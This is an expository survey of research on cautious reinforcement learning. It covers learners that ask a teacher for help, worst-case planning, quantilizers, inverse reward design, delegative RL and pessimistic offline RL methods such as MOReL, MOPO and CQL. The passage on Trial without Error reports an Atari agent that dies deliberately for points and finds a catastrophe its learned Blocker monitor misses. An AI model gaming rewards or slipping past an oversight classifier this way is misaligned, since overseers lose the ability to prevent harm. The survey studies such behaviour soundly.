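Clouse (1997) tried two rules for when a learner should ask. Under the first, it asks on a fixed share of its steps, regardless of what it knows. Under the second, it asks when the highest and lowest values among its available actions are close together, on the theory that it then has no clear preference. The survey reports that this second rule behaves oddly in mazes. The reason is that a wrong turn in a maze often adds only two steps, one there and one back. With γ = 0.99, that lowers the value by 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, so a learner that already knows the maze will see nearly equal values everywhere and keep asking. The rule can also keep a learner from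 asking when it should. In the earlier two-action example, the agent sees a wide gap between the values of A and B and may not ask, although it has hardly tried B.

Hans and colleagues (2008) call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ, and an action unsafe in a given state if it leads to a fatal transition. Their learner gradually tries the actions it considers safe, relying on a teacher's policy or on actions it has already found to be safe. The survey notes that this requires storing a lot of data.

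Hans and colleagues' teacher plans for the worst case, using a policy that maximizes the smallest reward still to come instead of the total. If one route gives rewards of 5, 5 and −1 and another gives 1, 1 and 1, the teacher takes the second, because its lowest reward is 1 rather than −1. Hans and colleagues therefore combined worst-case planning with a teacher twelve years before Cohen and Hutter, who made the learner the pessimist instead.

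Chernova and Veloso's (2009) robot learns from demonstrations using a classifier, a program that sorts situations by the action they call for and reports how confident it is. If the confidence is below a threshold, the robot asks for a demonstration and adds it to its training data, which makes it more confident in similar situations later. The survey describes this as closer to imitation than to safe RL. It is also the early method most like KnowNo, which also uses a confidence threshold.

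CoBot, a wheeled robot from Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University, had no arms, so it asked people nearby to press the lift button. It could also ask a passer-by where it was when its estimate of its position had become unreliable. Only the second request resembles those of the other learners, because the first did not arise from uncertainty about what to do.

### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

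Any rule that relies on recognizing danger requires that somebody define the danger or that the agent experience it. Geibel and Wysotzki's method, for example, learns the probability of ending in an "error state", such as a crash, by visiting error states repeatedly. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) wanted a learner that could avoid this. (The preprint dates from 2014, but their survey cites the work as 2012.) They defined a state as risky if the agent does not know it, and presented this definition as new.

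Their agent stores past cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and an estimated value. In a new state, it measures the distance to the nearest stored state. If that distance is no more than a threshold θ, the agent treats the state as known and starts from the stored action. Otherwise, it follows a teacher until it reaches a known state. The teacher in their experiments is an automatic controller that they assume to be safe but far from optimal.

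The agent first imitates the teacher, storing a case whenever it meets an unknown state. It then tries to improve on the stored actions by adding a little random noise to them, and it updates its memory only from episodes that score close to the best so far. The amount of noise, σ, sets how much risk the agent takes. It needs some noise to discover anything better, but a large σ may take it far outside the region it knows.

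García and Fernández applied the method to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. The helicopter task shows why the agent needs a rule for asking the teacher. They recorded everything the teacher did for 100 episodes, which gave them 600,000 cases, but an agent that copied the nearest case still crashed continually. Small errors took it into situations the teacher had never been in, where copying the nearest case didn't work.

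The method assumes that nearby states call for similar actions and that no error state lies within the familiar region. The survey also criticizes its authors' own method because an agent that waits until it has crossed θ may ask too late. In 2013, they and their colleagues replaced the sharp boundary with a probability of following the teacher that rises gradually as the agent nears the edge. The survey also discusses a method that Hailu and Sommer published in 1998, 14 years before the original method, with nearly the same test for when to ask. Their neural network starts with no neurons, calls the teacher when the nearest neuron is too far away, and then adds one.

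Of all the early rules, this one comes closest to the concern Cohen and Hutter later stated. The designer has to define distance, but doesn't have to list the dangerous states in advance for the agent to be careful about them. The rule doesn't consider the worst case over world-models, and it would struggle in the environments Cohen and Hutter had in mind, where an agent hardly ever sees the same state twice and closeness to an old state may not make an action safe.

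DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses the drift that ruined the copied helicopter policy, but its learner does not decide when to ask the expert. Training starts from an expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts, the expert labels each state the learner visits with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains again on all the labels collected so far. After a few rounds, the data include the learner's own mistakes and how to correct them. This procedure produces the slower, linear growth of errors that Levine and colleagues describe. DAgger improves the final policy, but it does not help the learner avoid bad states during training, because the learner has to reach those states for the expert to label them.

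### One taxonomy and a small circle

García and Fernández's 2015 survey covers most of this work. It lists Heger and Gaskett under worst cases that come from chance, and Nilim and El Ghaoui under worst cases that come from unknown parameters. The other main branch of its taxonomy has a heading "Ask for Help", which includes Clouse's work and García and Fernández's own method. The survey also discusses Hans and colleagues there, although their teacher would have fitted equally well under the worst-case criterion. According to the survey, an agent needs a teacher because, without outside knowledge, it has to enter a dangerous state before it can label that state dangerous.

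These fields also shared researchers. Bagnell co-wrote both the 2001 report on uncertain MDPs and the DAgger paper. The 2013 revision of García and Fernández's method borrows an exploration strategy that Fernández had developed with Veloso in 2006. Damien Ernst, who had worked with Fonteneau on worst-case planning from recorded trajectories, was one of the examiners of Alexander Hans's doctoral thesis. These links don't prove that a particular idea passed from one person to another, but robot learning, safe RL and learning from fixed data were clearly connected before 2016. A resemblance between two later papers in those fields could easily come from these earlier connections.

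### What the authors were worried about

Nilim and El Ghaoui applied their work to air traffic. Storms cause much of the delay in American airspace, and in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong said they aimed to send aircraft on less conservative routes, accepting some risk of a longer delay to reduce the expected one. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also helped fund the conference paper on robust MDPs and supported Iyengar, whose stated concern was that small errors in estimated probabilities can badly damage a plan.

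The work on teachers had equally practical aims. Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, cites gas turbine control and regrets how much human intervention RL still needs in practice. García and Fernández wanted to avoid crashed helicopters, damaged robots and bankrupt companies. They warn in their survey that some of the methods it covers were not designed for risky tasks and merely turned out to suit them.

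None of these stated motives concerns advanced AI. Sunehag and Hutter's work is closest in subject, because it belongs to a line of theory about idealized agents that could in principle learn to act in almost any environment, but they made their agent optimistic so that it would explore.

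## 2016 to early 2020: caution in alignment research and querying in robot learning

In 2016, alignment researchers began publishing designs for agents that hold back or let a person take over. In the same years, roboticists extended DAgger so that a learner would detect when its expert should act instead. Both groups could start from the methods in García and Fernández's survey, and a few researchers at the University of California, Berkeley worked in both fields.

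### Stopping short of the maximum

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted an agent that would do less damage when its objective left something out. Her example, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximizes profit would choose the most profitable plan even if that plan crashed the market.

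Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a human trader might come up with. It ranks these plans by expected profit and picks at random from the best fraction q. Suppose q is 0.1 and one in 1,000 of the trader's plans would cause a crash. At worst, all the crash-causing plans rank in the top tenth and make up 0.001/0.1 = 1% of it, so the quantilizer causes a crash at most 1% of the time, ten times the trader's rate. In general, keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by 1/q. As long as no plan's harm is negative, expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/q.

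A smaller q brings more profit but a weaker guarantee. At q = 0.001, the limit on the chance of a crash is 100%, so the guarantee is useless. The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. If an agent quantilizes ten choices in a row at q = 0.1 and the harm depends on how they combine, the factor can reach 10^10. A forum post, *When to use quantilization*, argues that the method is worth using only if some fairly common actions are much better than the typical one, and that the agent should otherwise just imitate.

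A quantilizer limits how hard the agent selects for a score that might be wrong, but it is not pessimistic in either of the senses used so far. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the designers don't have to say in advance what the harm would be.

### Safe exploration in *Concrete Problems*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was written for machine learning researchers and describes five problems related to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by learning systems. One of the five is safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues observe that designers can hard-code a manoeuvre to stop a robot helicopter hitting the ground, but that nobody could list every way an agent running a power grid might fail. Cohen and Hutter gave much the same reason for their pessimistic agent in 2020.

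The paper suggests both of the older ideas. An agent could optimize its worst-case performance or penalize variance. Amodei and colleagues refer readers to García and Fernández for this approach, and note that nobody had yet tried these methods with deep neural networks. An agent could also check risky actions with a human, but it may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for a person to judge. It would therefore have to work out which actions are truly risky, and find something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

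They return to the idea of asking for help when discussing agents that meet inputs unlike their training data. Robust MDPs and related methods offered conservative policies for such cases, but they knew of no work that combined these methods with a way of detecting unfamiliar inputs. García and Fernández's 2012 agent, which called on its teacher in unfamiliar states, had come close to doing so.

### Pessimism about the reward

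*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied worst-case planning to a different unknown, the reward the designer intended. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to drive over dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which she hadn't considered. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

Their robot treats the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose a function that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, so that

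P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

where β is how good a designer the robot takes her to be. There was no lava in training, so functions that value a lava cell at +5, 0 or −20 explain her choice equally well. The robot draws a sample of plausible reward functions and picks the route with the highest worst-case value. Suppose a short route costs 3 points and crosses one lava cell, while a detour costs 7. The worst cases are −23 and −7, so the robot takes the detour.

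Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions of the worst case. One picks the worst reward function for the whole route, and the other picks the worst one separately at each step, like the two valuations of the earlier plan to take C and then D. The step-by-step version is more conservative, but it worked better in their preliminary comparison. They suspected this was because a limited sample of reward functions may not include a single one that is suitably bad for every terrain, while the step-by-step version can use a different one for each. This is a practical reason for an assumption much like rectangularity in robust MDPs.

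Worst-case planning over rewards has its own difficulty, because rewards have no natural zero and the robot's choice can depend on the reference point. Suppose one action is worth 10 under one reward function and 4 under another, while a second action is worth 5 under both. If rewards are measured relative to the second action, the first has a worst case of −1 and the second always scores 0, so the robot takes the second. If they are measured relative to the first action, the second has a worst case of −5, so the robot takes the first. Of the reference points they tried, the average conditions in training worked best. This reference point makes the robot prefer routes like those it was designed for.

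In simple grid worlds where the robot's sensors identified each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. Because the robot avoided anything unfamiliar, it would also have avoided a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be "key". Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) added such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design* by having the user compare reward functions.

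### Watching the agent, and being asked by it

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn without making a single disastrous mistake. A person watched the agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The researchers then trained a "Blocker", a neural network that imitates the person's decisions, to take over. The overseer decides when to step in, so the agent does not ask for help.

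In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden actions were easy to recognize, the Blocker stopped all of them. An agent that only received a large penalty for catastrophes kept causing them because it periodically forgot the penalty. In Road Runner, a harder case, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level. After 16 million frames, it found a way to die, in a corner of the screen, that the Blocker failed to recognize. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate after retraining was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

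Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time by multiplying the time per observation by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt only one in every 100,000 observations, and the same training would then take 110 days. They therefore suggested calling the overseer only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but left this for future work.

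Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom MIRI supported, did let the agent decide. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with an example with two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second possible world, their effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot find out safely by itself.

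Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor, or mentor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a best long-run action with probability above some small ε. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each covering both the environment and the advisor's habits. At intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current credences and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise it delegates. In the two-world example, an agent whose policy selects *a* must delegate, because an advisor in the second world would never take *a*. The advisor takes *a*, which rules out the second world, and the agent no longer needs to delegate.

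The proof depends on how much the agent learns by delegating. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation is informative, and the total amount it can learn is limited. It also drops any hypothesis whose credence falls below a threshold η. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, Kosoy's formula limits the expected number of delegations to about 6,000, however long the agent runs. This assumes that the agent never drops the true hypothesis, and the chance that it does is at most 9% with these values.

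Kosoy's main result bounds the agent's regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the reward the best policy would get. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, with η adjusted to suit, the bound on average regret per step falls tenfold and the bound on delegations rises only tenfold. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for learners that use human help or prior knowledge to avoid traps. The result covers only small, fully listed sets of MDPs.

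Kosoy's agent checks whether an action is safe by taking the worst case over hypotheses, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the minimum over world-models. Both agents have a mentor and ignore hypotheses with little credence. But Kosoy's agent uses the worst case only for this safety check. It chooses among policies by their value under a single sampled hypothesis, which need not be pessimistic.

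### Robots that give up the controls

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, pointed out that DAgger constantly needs labels from the expert, which is expensive and exhausting if the expert is a human driver. Their version, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts, without consulting the expert, whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. They set the threshold at a squared difference of 0.0025, or a difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those states are added to the training data.

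Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. Even a learner trained only by imitation completed every lap when the safety network could hand control to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner could drive the test tracks perfectly by itself, and it had improved much faster than under ordinary DAgger.

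Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argued in *EnsembleDAgger* that a single limit on how far the learner's action may differ from the expert's is too strict on an open road and too loose next to a wall. Their learner is an ensemble of neural networks, ten of them in one experiment. It may act only if its average action is close to the expert's and the networks agree with one another. Suppose the expert would steer at 0.30 and the ten networks average 0.31, but their outputs range from −0.5 to 1. Checking only the average would let the learner drive, although it matched the expert by luck. EnsembleDAgger would give control to the expert because the networks disagree.

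The rule relies on the assumption that experts avoid danger, so a state unlike any in their demonstrations is more likely to be near a failure. García and Fernández's learner had treated unfamiliar states as risky for a similar reason. On a simulated pendulum, Menda and colleagues found that the networks' disagreement was a good measure of unfamiliarity, while the comparison with the expert often let the learner act where it happened to agree with the expert. However, that comparison needs the expert's action, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes EnsembleDAgger as requiring one from the expert at every time step. So although EnsembleDAgger determines whether the learner or the expert acts, it saves the expert little work.

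Brown, Cui and Niekum's *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the robot-learning work most like inverse reward design. The robot infers a range of plausible reward functions from demonstrations. For each starting state, it calculates how much its current policy would lose if each function were the true one. It then asks for a demonstration from the state where a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, is greatest. Suppose the policy would lose 1 point from state X under all 100 sampled functions, and 10 points from state Y under six of them and nothing under the rest. The average loss is larger at X, but the 95th percentile is 1 at X and 10 at Y, so the robot asks about Y. It can stop asking once this percentile is low enough for every starting state. The method outperformed standard ways of choosing queries in grid worlds, simulated driving and a table-setting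 task.

### One community at Berkeley, looser ties elsewhere

The alignment and robotics communities overlapped in work on uncertain rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* had five authors (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan), who all listed Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science as an affiliation. Abbeel also listed OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute. He had studied safe exploration with Moldovan in 2012. Dragan is a roboticist, and Russell had helped to write a 2015 set of research priorities for beneficial AI. The team's funders included the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, which support work on risks from AI, as well as the US Air Force's research office and the NSF.

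Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who both worked on *Concrete Problems*, had also done robotics research. Steinhardt had published on the control of uncertain systems in a robotics journal in 2012, and Christiano was the first author of a 2016 paper, written with Abbeel and others, on transferring skills from simulation to the real world. Abbeel had also written with Sergey Levine, who later wrote the offline RL review with Kumar and colleagues. An idea could therefore have reached any of the three literatures through people who knew each other.

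The reference lists show weaker links between the papers about when to hand over control.

| Preprint | Relevant works cited | Relevant works not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Cho, May 2016 | DAgger | Any alignment paper; García and Fernández; Chernova and Veloso |
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | Quantilizers; DAgger; García and Fernández; Iyengar; Nilim and El Ghaoui; Moldovan and Abbeel | SafeDAgger; Clouse; Chernova and Veloso |
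| Saunders and colleagues, July 2017 | *Concrete Problems*; García and Fernández; Hilleli and El-Yaniv on robotic tasks | DAgger; SafeDAgger; Clouse |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, November 2017 | *Concrete Problems*; robotics papers on shared control and on learning preferences | Robust MDPs; DAgger; quantilizers |
| Kosoy, July 2019 | Clouse; García and Fernández | Any alignment paper; robot-learning papers on when to ask |

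Amodei and colleagues had only about a month in which to notice SafeDAgger, so leaving it out means little. Saunders and colleagues had more than a year, and SafeDAgger addressed a problem they described as open, how to predict when the overseer is needed. They probably didn't know of it, since they had good reason to cite it. But that does not prove a divide between fields, because Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger paper did not cite Chernova and Veloso, whose robot had used a confidence threshold to decide when to ask seven years earlier, even though both papers are about learning from demonstrations.

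Saunders and colleagues took at least one idea from robot learning, which was to let the human overseer define what counts as a catastrophe. They credit Hilleli and El-Yaniv's preprint of December 2016 for this. According to *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Hilleli and El-Yaniv also trained a classifier to detect unsafe states and trigger a safe policy, which sounds much like the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues may have borrowed that too, but they cite the preprint only for the definition, and two of them posted their own paper on human intervention in RL in January 2017.

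Citations soon went in the other direction. The same 2018 paper credits Saunders and colleagues' method with training agents "without a single catastrophe", although the method did not prevent every catastrophe in the game Road Runner. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, also cites Saunders and colleagues.

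Kosoy's reference list, which has only nine entries, is the clearest evidence that alignment research and robot learning drew on a common source. Kosoy takes the term "ask for help" from Clouse's 1997 report, which García and Fernández's survey also covers. An alignment researcher and a roboticist could therefore both have built on Clouse to design a learner that asks for help, without reading each other's work. Kosoy's stated motives would not have revealed the connection to alignment, since the examples are spacecraft, surgery and rescue work.

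## 2019 to 2020: how offline reinforcement learning turned to pessimism

In 2019, most offline RL methods dealt with limited data by keeping the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. In 2020, researchers began to explicitly lower the estimated values of uncertain actions, and by December Jin and colleagues had proved a limit on how far such a learner's policy can fall short of the best one. Five of the papers behind this change appeared within eight months. They are also a useful test of how reliably researchers in one field cite relevant work they know about.

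### Why untried actions look good

Q-learning, including its neural-network versions, estimates the value of an action from the reward it brought and the value of the state it led to:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The dataset records which action somebody took in s′, but the maximum is taken over every action available there, including those nobody tried. The network outputs a value for each untried action by extrapolating from other states and actions. Some of these values will be too high and some too low, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

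Suppose ten actions are available in s′, each with a true value of 5. The data cover only one of them, which the network values correctly. Its estimates for the other nine have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 8, so the agent overvalues whatever led to s′ by about 3 points. If the estimates at the previous state have similar errors around that inflated value, the excess grows to 6 points, and after ten such steps it reaches about 30 (ignoring discounting). An offline agent can't correct the error by trying the overrated action.

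Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup called this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and Fu (2019) called it bootstrapping error because the learner builds its estimates on other estimates. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained learners on recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A standard precaution is to train two value networks and use the lower estimate, but on one dataset this still overestimated the policy's value by 3.7 million. Using the lowest of twenty estimates overestimated it by about 24,000. More data of the same kind may not help, since they found that the problem could persist with a million samples.

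*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (October 2019) provided evidence that the problem was general. It reports that existing algorithms, trained on recorded Atari games, played worse than the policy that had made the recordings.

### Staying close to the recorded behaviour

The early remedies limited which actions the learner could consider. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) wanted a policy guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline policy that collected the data. Their learner, SPIBB, falls back on the baseline when it is too uncertain. They credit the idea to the "knows-what-it-knows" paradigm, in which a learner must recognize when it cannot make a reliable prediction.

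SPIBB is the offline method from this period that most resembles an agent asking for help. It leaves the decision to a policy already in use, much as García and Fernández's agent followed its teacher in unfamiliar states. But SPIBB doesn't query anyone, so deferring gives it no new information.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's method, BCQ, trains a second network to generate actions like those in the dataset and has the learner choose among them. Kumar, Tucker and Fu's method, BEAR, restricts the actions that the learner may use when it computes its targets. Both methods stop the learner from taking the maximum over actions unlike those in its training data.

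These constraints keep the learned policy near the recorded one, which limits how good it can be if the recorded policy was poor. Many methods that use them also need a separate model of the recorded behaviour, which is hard to fit when the data come from several different policies. The papers of 2020 tried to avoid one or both of these problems.

### MOReL: halting at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, posted in May 2020) fits a model of the environment to the data, then plans in a pessimistic version of that model. This version treats each combination of a state and an action as known or unknown. Known combinations behave as the original model predicts, while unknown ones lead to an added state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step.

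With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, being stuck in HALT is worth −100. A shortcut worth 20 points in the model is worth about −99 in the copy if its first step is unknown. A planner using the copy will avoid the shortcut if it has any reasonable alternative.

Kidambi and colleagues trained four neural networks from different random starting points to predict the next state. MOReL treats a combination of state and action as unknown, and ends the imagined episode, when the largest disagreement among the networks' predictions exceeds a threshold. Menda and colleagues had used the same kind of signal two years earlier in EnsembleDAgger to decide when an expert should take the controls.

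Kidambi and colleagues trace the split between known and unknown states to Rmax and a related exploration method, E³, and remark that neither had used it to encourage pessimism. MOReL reverses Rmax's optimism by making unknown states as unattractive as possible.

Their guarantee depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory. With unlimited data, perfect planning and rewards between −1 and 1, the loss is at most

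2/(1 − γ) × expected value of γᵀ

where T is the number of steps before that happens. With γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1.3 points if T is 500, but it could reach 181 if T is 10, out of a possible range of 200. Kidambi and colleagues also constructed a problem in which every offline method must lose nearly as much as their general bound allows, so the weakness at small T comes from the missing data and not from MOReL in particular.

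In its original tests, MOReL had the best score in 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and dataset. Planning in the learned model without HALT worked about as well as BCQ and BEAR at first, but performance often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of improvement. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the HALT state does not appear in the authors' code and that the code's penalty differs from the paper's. The scores are therefore weaker evidence for the method as described. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a similar final state, with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty.

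### MOPO: charging for uncertainty

Later in May 2020, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed a softer version. Their learner also plans in a learned model, but uncertain steps cost it points instead of ending the episode:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts the error into lost reward. A policy can therefore take a few uncertain steps if the reward they lead to outweighs the penalty, which MOReL would never allow.

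The theory sets λ according to how much reward a wrong prediction could lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no state is worth more than 100. If the model's probabilities for the next state may be off by 0.05, the mistake could lose up to 0.99 × 100 × 0.05, or about 5 points. That is a large penalty for a step whose reward is at most 1, and in practice Yu and colleagues left λ for the user to tune.

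They also had no way to compute u exactly. Each network in their ensemble predicts a spread of possible next states as well as an average, and they used the largest predicted spread as the penalty. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. The penalty also mixes ignorance with chance, because a network may predict a wide spread for an action that the data cover thoroughly but whose results vary randomly. The implemented method therefore partly penalizes risk in the older sense, which García and Fernández distinguished from ignorance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, describes the usual penalty in such methods as disagreement between networks, which measures ignorance more directly. Yu and colleagues also tried disagreement, which did about as well on standard tasks and worse on the tasks that took the learner furthest from its data.

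The first of those harder tasks used recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and required a policy that would make it jump. Under the reward for jumping, the best recorded run scored 1,809, planning without a penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. In the second task, a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly better than the best recording, and planning without a penalty scored 14. MOPO also worked at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90. So a pessimistic learner could go beyond the behaviour in its recordings, but it still needed data about behaviour that was very different.

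*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats MOReL and MOPO as closely related and likens MOPO's penalty to the lower confidence bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for training real robots.

### Conservative Q-learning: pushing values down

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues posted in June 2020, needs neither a model of the environment nor an estimate of uncertainty. It adds a term to the quantity that the value network minimizes during training:

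α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared error

The squared error measures the gap between Q and the usual target. The added term lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the records. If the policy's actions match those in the records exactly, the two effects cancel.

Suppose there is one decision, and the records show action A 90% of the time and action B 10%. If the learned policy always takes B, minimizing this quantity puts B's value 9α below its ordinary estimate and A's value α above. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated average value is below its true value, but as action A shows, CQL doesn't give a lower bound for every action. A simpler version without the "recorded actions" part puts every action's estimated value below its true value, but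 it is more pessimistic than necessary. On the Hopper dataset mentioned earlier, the simpler version underestimated the policy's value by 151 and CQL by 43, while BEAR overestimated the value of its own policy by 66.

They also show that CQL amounts to maximizing the ordinary estimated return minus a charge for departing from the records. For a single decision, the charge is

α × (sum over actions of π(a)²/β(a) − 1)

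where π(a) is how often the new policy takes an action and β(a) is how often the recorded policy did. If the ordinary estimates are 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B and α is 0.1, the best policy by this standard takes B 28% of the time. That is a compromise between copying the records (10%) and trusting the estimates (100%).

CQL's penalty for an action depends on the proportion of records that contain it. B is penalized as much with 2 trials in 20 records as with 2,000 in 20,000, unless the designer lowers α, which Kumar and colleagues say is possible with more data. The penalty in a lower confidence bound shrinks automatically with every trial. So although CQL gives a pessimistic estimate of the policy's value, it measures unfamiliarity much as the earlier constraints did.

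CQL was easy to adopt because it needed only about 20 extra lines of code, and the CQL paper reported final scores two to five times higher than those of earlier methods on many tasks. Researchers are still trying to reduce its excess pessimism. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative estimates with updates that span several recorded steps, partly to make the estimates less pessimistic.

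### Naming the principle

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, set out in September to explain why all these methods worked. They start with a bound that applies to anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate:

loss ≤ min over x of [best true value − estimate of x] + max over x of [estimate of x − true value of x]

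Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and the learner estimates it at 9. A thousand other policies are worth 2 each, and the learner estimates them all correctly except one, which it puts at 9.5. It picks that one and loses 8. The bound, (10 − 9.5) + (9.5 − 2), is also 8. One large overestimate caused this loss, while underestimating all thousand poor policies would have caused none. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty makes overestimates rarer but underestimates more common.

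Real problems usually have far more possible policies than data points, and most of those policies are bad, so an ordinary learner has many chances to make this mistake.

Buckman and colleagues also show that a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour is a special case of a penalty for uncertainty, one that assumes maximum uncertainty about every departure, regardless of the data. On this account, methods like BCQ, BEAR and SPIBB were already pessimistic, or close to it, though their papers did not use the word. But a learner that makes this assumption wastes information in the data and may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues put CQL in the same group and expected better measures of uncertainty to make the whole group obsolete. Kim and Oh's paper suggests that CQL has not become obsolete.

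Their experiments mostly matched the theory, with one exception that showed pessimism can hurt performance when the data already cover the alternatives. In Freeway, a simplified Atari game, an ordinary learner did nearly as well as possible on datasets with a moderate amount of random play, while a pessimistic one barely improved on imitation.

### Why the loss is at most twice the penalty

In December 2020, Jin and colleagues turned the principle into a guarantee for problems with many steps. Their learner works backwards from the final step. For each action, it estimates the reward plus the pessimistic value V̂ of the next state, and then subtracts a penalty Γ:

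Q̂(s, a) = estimate of [r + V̂(s′)] − Γ(s, a)

The learner takes the action with the highest Q̂ and sets V̂(s) to that value. The proof requires Γ to be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than Γ. Then Q̂ never exceeds the true average of r + V̂(s′) and is at most 2Γ below it. The gap reaches 2Γ when the estimate is already too low by Γ and the learner subtracts Γ again.

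Since Q̂ is never too high at any step, the learned policy really earns at least V̂. It remains to compare V̂ with V*, the value of the best policy. Let a* be the action the best policy takes in state s. The learner chose the action with the highest Q̂, so V̂(s) is at least Q̂(s, a*), and therefore

V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2Γ(s, a*) + average of [V*(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The bracket contains the same gap at the next state. Applying the inequality there, and so on to the final step, gives

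V* − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 × expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path

If the best policy takes three steps with penalties of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, the learner loses at most 0.20, twice their sum. Large penalties on other actions, even thousands of them, would not change this bound. If the best policy relies on an action the data hardly cover, the bound guarantees very little.

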